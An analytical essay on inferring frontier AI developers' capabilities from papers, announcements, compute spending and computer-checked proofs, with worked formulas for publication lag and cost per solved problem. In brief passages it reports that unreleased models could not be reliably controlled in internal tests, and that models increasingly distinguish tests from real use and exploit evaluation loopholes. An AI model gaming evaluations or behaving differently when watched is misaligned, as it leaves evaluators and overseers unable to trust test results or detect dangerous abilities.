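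The chip-rental rule may give such countries a small opening. Bloomberg has reported that Asia has spare computing capacity now that Chinese customers are leaving. But these countries are still exposed to decisions made elsewhere. On June 12 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting it off for everyone. Anyone who had built a service on Fable lost that service the same day. A company running downloaded weights would have kept its service, though it would still need a foreign developer to release the next version.

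## What published papers can and cannot show about progress

Most people outside the leading developers follow AI through papers, company announcements and news stories about both. These sources lag behind the work itself because developers use a method before they describe it. They also mostly cover what worked. They may give a model's score, but they usually omit how to reproduce it. Academic studies often test models that newer ones have already replaced.

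Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* reported in June 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. A Spanish team argued that the models had learned to stop when they were stuck, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, and other critics noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. Whoever was right, the experiments could not show what the best models could do that June. The models Apple tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, but Anthropic had released Claude 4 in May and OpenAI had released the full o3 in April.

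Literature reviews lag even further behind. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length kept at least tripling each year, it would have passed 75 minutes by December, making the report's figure too low by a factor of 2.5.

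### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose a developer starts using a better training method today and a paper describes it a year from now. A reader of that paper will then be looking at year-old technique. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every h months, and papers appear d months after first use, the reader sees efficiency behind the true level by a factor of

2^(d / h)

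If a developer's unpublished methods are 12 months ahead of published ones, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months (the estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023), the published methods need 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much compute. A reader who calculates from papers that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP should therefore expect the developer to need about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

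The calculation assumes that every improvement is published exactly a year late, that the rate of improvement is steady, that each method saves the same share of compute at every scale, and that the reader sees each paper the day it appears. Changing one assumption at a time shows roughly how much each one matters.

| Assumption changed | Factor by which the reader is behind |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
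| Half of the progress comes out at once | 1.7 |
| Compute needs halve every 14 months | 1.8 |
| Compute needs halve every five months | 5.3 |
| The reader relies on a survey that is another year old | 8 |

A harder problem is that the eight-month estimate itself comes from published results. If the leading developers improved faster in private, the estimate would miss it and the true factor would be higher. However, a developer's first use of a method is often a small trial, and the developer may need months more before the method helps a finished product. Counting from the first trial therefore makes the delay look longer than it is. The formula also leaves out methods that are never published, because they have no delay to measure.

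### Models that stay inside the company

Papers understate progress most when a developer has a strong system it hasn't released. In July 2025 OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with an experimental model, and did not expect the improvements behind it to reach its commercial models for several more months. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that did noticeably better than its predecessors on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell. If the generated data is used for training, an unreleased model can still improve the models that customers use.

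OpenAI had a stronger internal model the month it launched GPT-6 Astra. On September 8, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and credited an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

On November 24 Axios published a longer account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays that the models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models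 for internal use only, and whether to keep training new ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may slow down or hold back releases. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the companies do hold more back, public models will become a poorer guide to what the most advanced models can do.

The people Axios spoke to are anonymous, and some want training to stop, which might incline them to stress how powerful the models are. The companies also have a reason to encourage that impression, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But part of the account rests on work that outsiders can check. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. That is very good evidence of a gap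 in mathematics. For other kinds of work, readers have to rely mostly on what the sources say.

OpenAI also published a direct measurement that month in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's internal figures for log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct token in a test text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the internal model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

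In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the accompanying chart as showing little gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a leap, with a further gap between the released models and the next internal one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. Someone relying on published papers could reasonably have concluded at the end of 2025 that learning from raw text had nearly stopped yielding improvements, and would have had no way to see the change when it came.

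Even this disclosure has narrow uses. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no other developer has released comparable figures. The measure also misses what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but they don't show how a competitor could lower its own loss.

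### Scores without a method or a check

Announcements can also make progress look greater than it is. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" meant he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Weil deleted the post. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems.

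The following summer, OpenAI released ten new results from Astra, which was still unreleased, and Bloom called them "big news" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This time the company published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so readers did not have to rely on a manager's post.

A correct proof still doesn't show how often the system succeeds. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 for each of the ten problems, at the token prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If a company tries N problems at a cost of c each and solves S of them, a solution really costs

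c × N / S

The same ten published proofs could come from attempting ten problems or 500. At $200 per problem attempted, ten problems would cost $2,000, with a success rate of 100 percent, while 500 would cost $100,000, with a success rate of 2 percent.

Letting outsiders choose the problems removes this difficulty. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems under the name First Proof. OpenAI shared its attempts from a run on all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) but did not identify the model. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a panel of mathematicians set up by OpenAI later recommended that AI companies publish Lean proofs and information on how they select problems.

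Ordinary benchmark scores are harder to check than proofs. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that only some gave outside testers access before release. An outsider can run the same public test on the released model, get a different score, and be unable to tell whether the company used a better prompt, more attempts per question or more computing time.

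### DeepSeek's $6 million

DeepSeek's V3 report gave a training cost of $5.6 million. This was 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each, and it covered only the final training run. When DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, many people misread the figure as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

People compared DeepSeek's detailed figure of $5.6 million with the $100 million that Sam Altman had loosely mentioned for GPT-4, although the two figures measured different things. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025), a summary of an interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim, attributes the shock largely to American companies' silence about costs. According to the same summary, DeepSeek's parent fund had acquired 5,000 to 10,000 of Nvidia's A100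 chips in 2022. At $10,000 each, a rough guess at the price, those chips alone would have cost $50 million to $100 million, about nine to 18 times the $5.6 million.

The gap between V3 and GPT-4 is smaller in training compute than in dollars. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10^25 by outside estimates, or 7.6 times as much. V3 came out 21 months later. If compute needs halve every eight months, ordinary progress would reduce them by a factor of 2^(21/8), or 6.2, over that time. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but by much less than the ratio of $100 million to $6 million suggests.

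Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued much the same that January, and disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Anthropic had published that figure when it released the model, the comparison with GPT-4 might never have caught on. A careful reading of DeepSeek's report supports neither the readers who decided that chips no longer mattered nor those who decided that DeepSeek must have lied.

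### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the widely held belief that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. On November 23, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants are easy to compute, but the result means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute large permanents in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix.

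Anyone with a computer can check these results. For VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic published a 70-page paper, the Lean files and instructions for running them, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof passed three independently written checking programs, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement in the files matches the paper's claim, but that is far less work than following the 70-page argument.

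The companies disclosed less about the systems that produced the proofs. Anthropic's repository credits "an internal research Claude model", and OpenAI likewise credited an internal model for the ETH result. OpenAI dated the discovery to October 16 and the Lean check to the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Three experts who agreed to organise a review asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI promised to publish it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" that scientists still have to turn into understanding.

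The companies described the runs behind some other results in more detail. According to The Next Web, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. Anthropic gave an unusually full account of a smaller result, a new lower bound that came out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. An employee who is not a mathematician asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The whole project took 31 million output tokens, which would cost $1,240 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.2.

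These details help an outsider judge how much computing a discovery takes once the model exists. They don't include the model's size, training data, training compute or the reinforcement learning that made it good at mathematics, so a rival could read every proof and be no closer to building the system.

Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that releasing a proof does not give others equal access to the tools that produced it. His co-author Russell Impagliazzo said that a human who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often "more valuable than the solution itself", and that access to the model would be the nearest substitute for that thinking (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*).

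### Why both companies got there at once

According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic also dated its ETH refutation to October 16, and the two proofs were nearly identical. Impagliazzo called the timing a complete shock. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the VP ≠ VNP papers came out about four hours apart and that their proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

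One explanation is that the two companies have unpublished training methods that are about equally effective. They might have discovered the same methods separately, as DeepSeek and ByteDance did when both loosened GRPO's limits, or engineers might have carried them from one company to the other. The companies' methods might also differ substantially and happen to produce models that are equally good at math.

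Publication dates are weak evidence for any of this. Anthropic released its ETH proof within hours of OpenAI's, ten days after both companies say they had one, so it may have timed its release to match. The shared discovery date is more striking, although each company reported its own date. News can also spread before publication. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians before the Navier–Stokes announcement. A company that hears a rival has solved a problem can set its own model to work on it, knowing that a solution exists.

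Both models had also learned from the same mathematical literature, and a problem may have one short solution that any sufficiently strong solver finds. This would explain the nearly identical ETH proofs without any shared secret. Root.cz notes that many of the new results use the geometry of tensors as a common framework, so one discovery may have put several others within everyone's reach at the same time.

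Ideas can also come from outside a company. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge were working on problems related to Navier–Stokes and published computer-checked preprints of their own. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work began, and Axios treats the central issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Although the dispute concerns Navier–Stokes, it shows how two results can appear together because they share a source.

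Chance deserves more credit than it usually gets. Suppose each company's model solves the same 30 problems within the same 60 days, each on a random day. The probability that at least one problem falls to both on the same day is

1 − (59/60)^30

or about 40 percent. The 30 and the 60 are invented, but OpenAI alone had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, so there were plenty of opportunities for a coincidence.

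The autumn's results make it unlikely that either company was a year ahead of the other in mathematics. If a secret had given one of them such a lead, that company should have produced a long run of proofs that the other couldn't match. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the two companies train their models in the same way, and they don't show how long a third company would need to match them.

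### A method for outsiders

An outsider can judge a developer's progress better by treating each kind of evidence as a bound than by only reading papers. The claim being tested must first specify a date, a system and a measure, because the meaning of "AI can't do X" changes every few months. A demonstrated result then sets a lower bound on what the developer can do, and limits on money and chips set an upper bound on what it could have done. An estimate should include the whole range between these bounds.

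Independent tests of released products give a lower bound on what a developer can do, but that bound may be well below the developer's actual abilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so a test of the public version would have understated them. Test scores may also be too high if the questions were in the training data, so private tests deserve more weight.

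Official evaluators such as Britain's AISI and the American CAISI sometimes get earlier or less restricted access than customers, which raises the minimum level of capability that outsiders can establish. But they can test only what a company gives them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. An official test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than one that does find one.

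An open replication gives a lower bound on leading developers' efficiency. If a fully public recipe reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP, a leading developer can presumably reach it with that much or less. The delay calculation gives an estimate of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 1.9 to 5.5 × 10^24 across the halving times in the table. The inference fails when the open model learned from a stronger model's answers, as Olmo 3 did, because the recipe then leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Failed attempts are also rarely published, and counting them would make replication look harder.

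The price of using a model is an upper limit on the cost of running it, provided the company isn't selling at a loss. But prices can fall without any technical progress. If a company's gross margin falls from 60 to 50 percent while its costs stay the same, its price drops by 20 percent.

Chip purchases set an upper limit on a company's total compute. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt in the autumn for Google's TPU chips. If each chip, with its share of buildings and networking, cost $40,000 (an illustrative figure), that would pay for about 1.6 million chips. But the debt doesn't show how many chips are running, since they may arrive over several years. The total also doesn't show how a company divides its computing among the final training run, experiments and customers, and it may leave out chips rented through intermediaries.

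Hiring is better evidence of what a developer is working on than of what it has achieved. A developer that recruits hundreds of lawyers to write practice problems is probably training a model on legal work, but an outsider can't tell whether the training succeeded. Job notices can also stay up after the projects they were written for have ended.

Court filings sometimes contain details that no company would volunteer, and witnesses face penalties for lying. However, the filings are usually years old by the time they become public, and a complaint presents only one side's account. Filings also tend to describe a secret without revealing it. xAI's complaint alleged that Li's slides covered training recipes, but it did not include enough detail for a reader to train a model. The registration statement that Anthropic filed for its share sale is more current, and companies can be liable for misleading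 investors. It should be a better source on spending than on technique.

A company's own measurements can be the only evidence about the work done inside it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 35 percent for launching training runs to 79 percent for monitoring them. OpenAI chose the tasks and estimated how long they would take a person, so the increase is more informative than the rate itself, and neither can be compared with another company's figures.

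Several of these sources can share one origin. Ten news stories about the same press call count as one piece of evidence, and so do two estimates of a model's compute that both start from its benchmark score. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources have separate origins, such as a chip order and an independent test.

### Trying the method on one claim

In December 2024 a careful reader of papers might have argued that rewarding a language model only for correct final answers doesn't teach it to reason at length, because no paper had shown it doing so. How much the missing paper matters depends on how likely somebody would have been to publish one. Let P be the probability, before looking at the literature, that the technique works, and q the chance that a paper would have appeared by now if it did. After finding no such paper, the probability should be

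P(1 − q) / (1 − Pq)

Suppose P starts at 50 percent. For a cheap technique that thousands of academics could have tried, q might be 90 percent, and the absence of a published result lowers the probability to 9 percent. For a technique that needs a very large model, in a field where the few companies able to test it keep their results secret, q might be 20 percent, and the probability falls only to 44 percent. These values of q are guesses, but readers who write down their own values at least have to justify them.

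The other evidence suggested the opposite. OpenAI had been selling a preview of o1 since September, and anyone who tested it could see that it was clearly better at mathematics than earlier models. Since OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, outsiders could be fairly confident that some form of it produced long reasoning, but they could not tell whether final-answer rewards were enough. Until DeepSeek settled the question on January 20, 2025, the right conclusion was that the technique might well work and that the papers could not show whether it did.

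DeepSeek reported that its attempts at step-by-step grading and tree search had failed. It cautioned that this didn't prove the methods don't work, but some readers drew that conclusion anyway. One team's failure is only modest evidence against a method when results depend so much on details. ByteDance's first attempt with DeepSeek's published algorithm scored 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, and it reached 50 percent only after five fixes. If the team had stopped at 30, it could have written a paper reporting that the method did not replicate.
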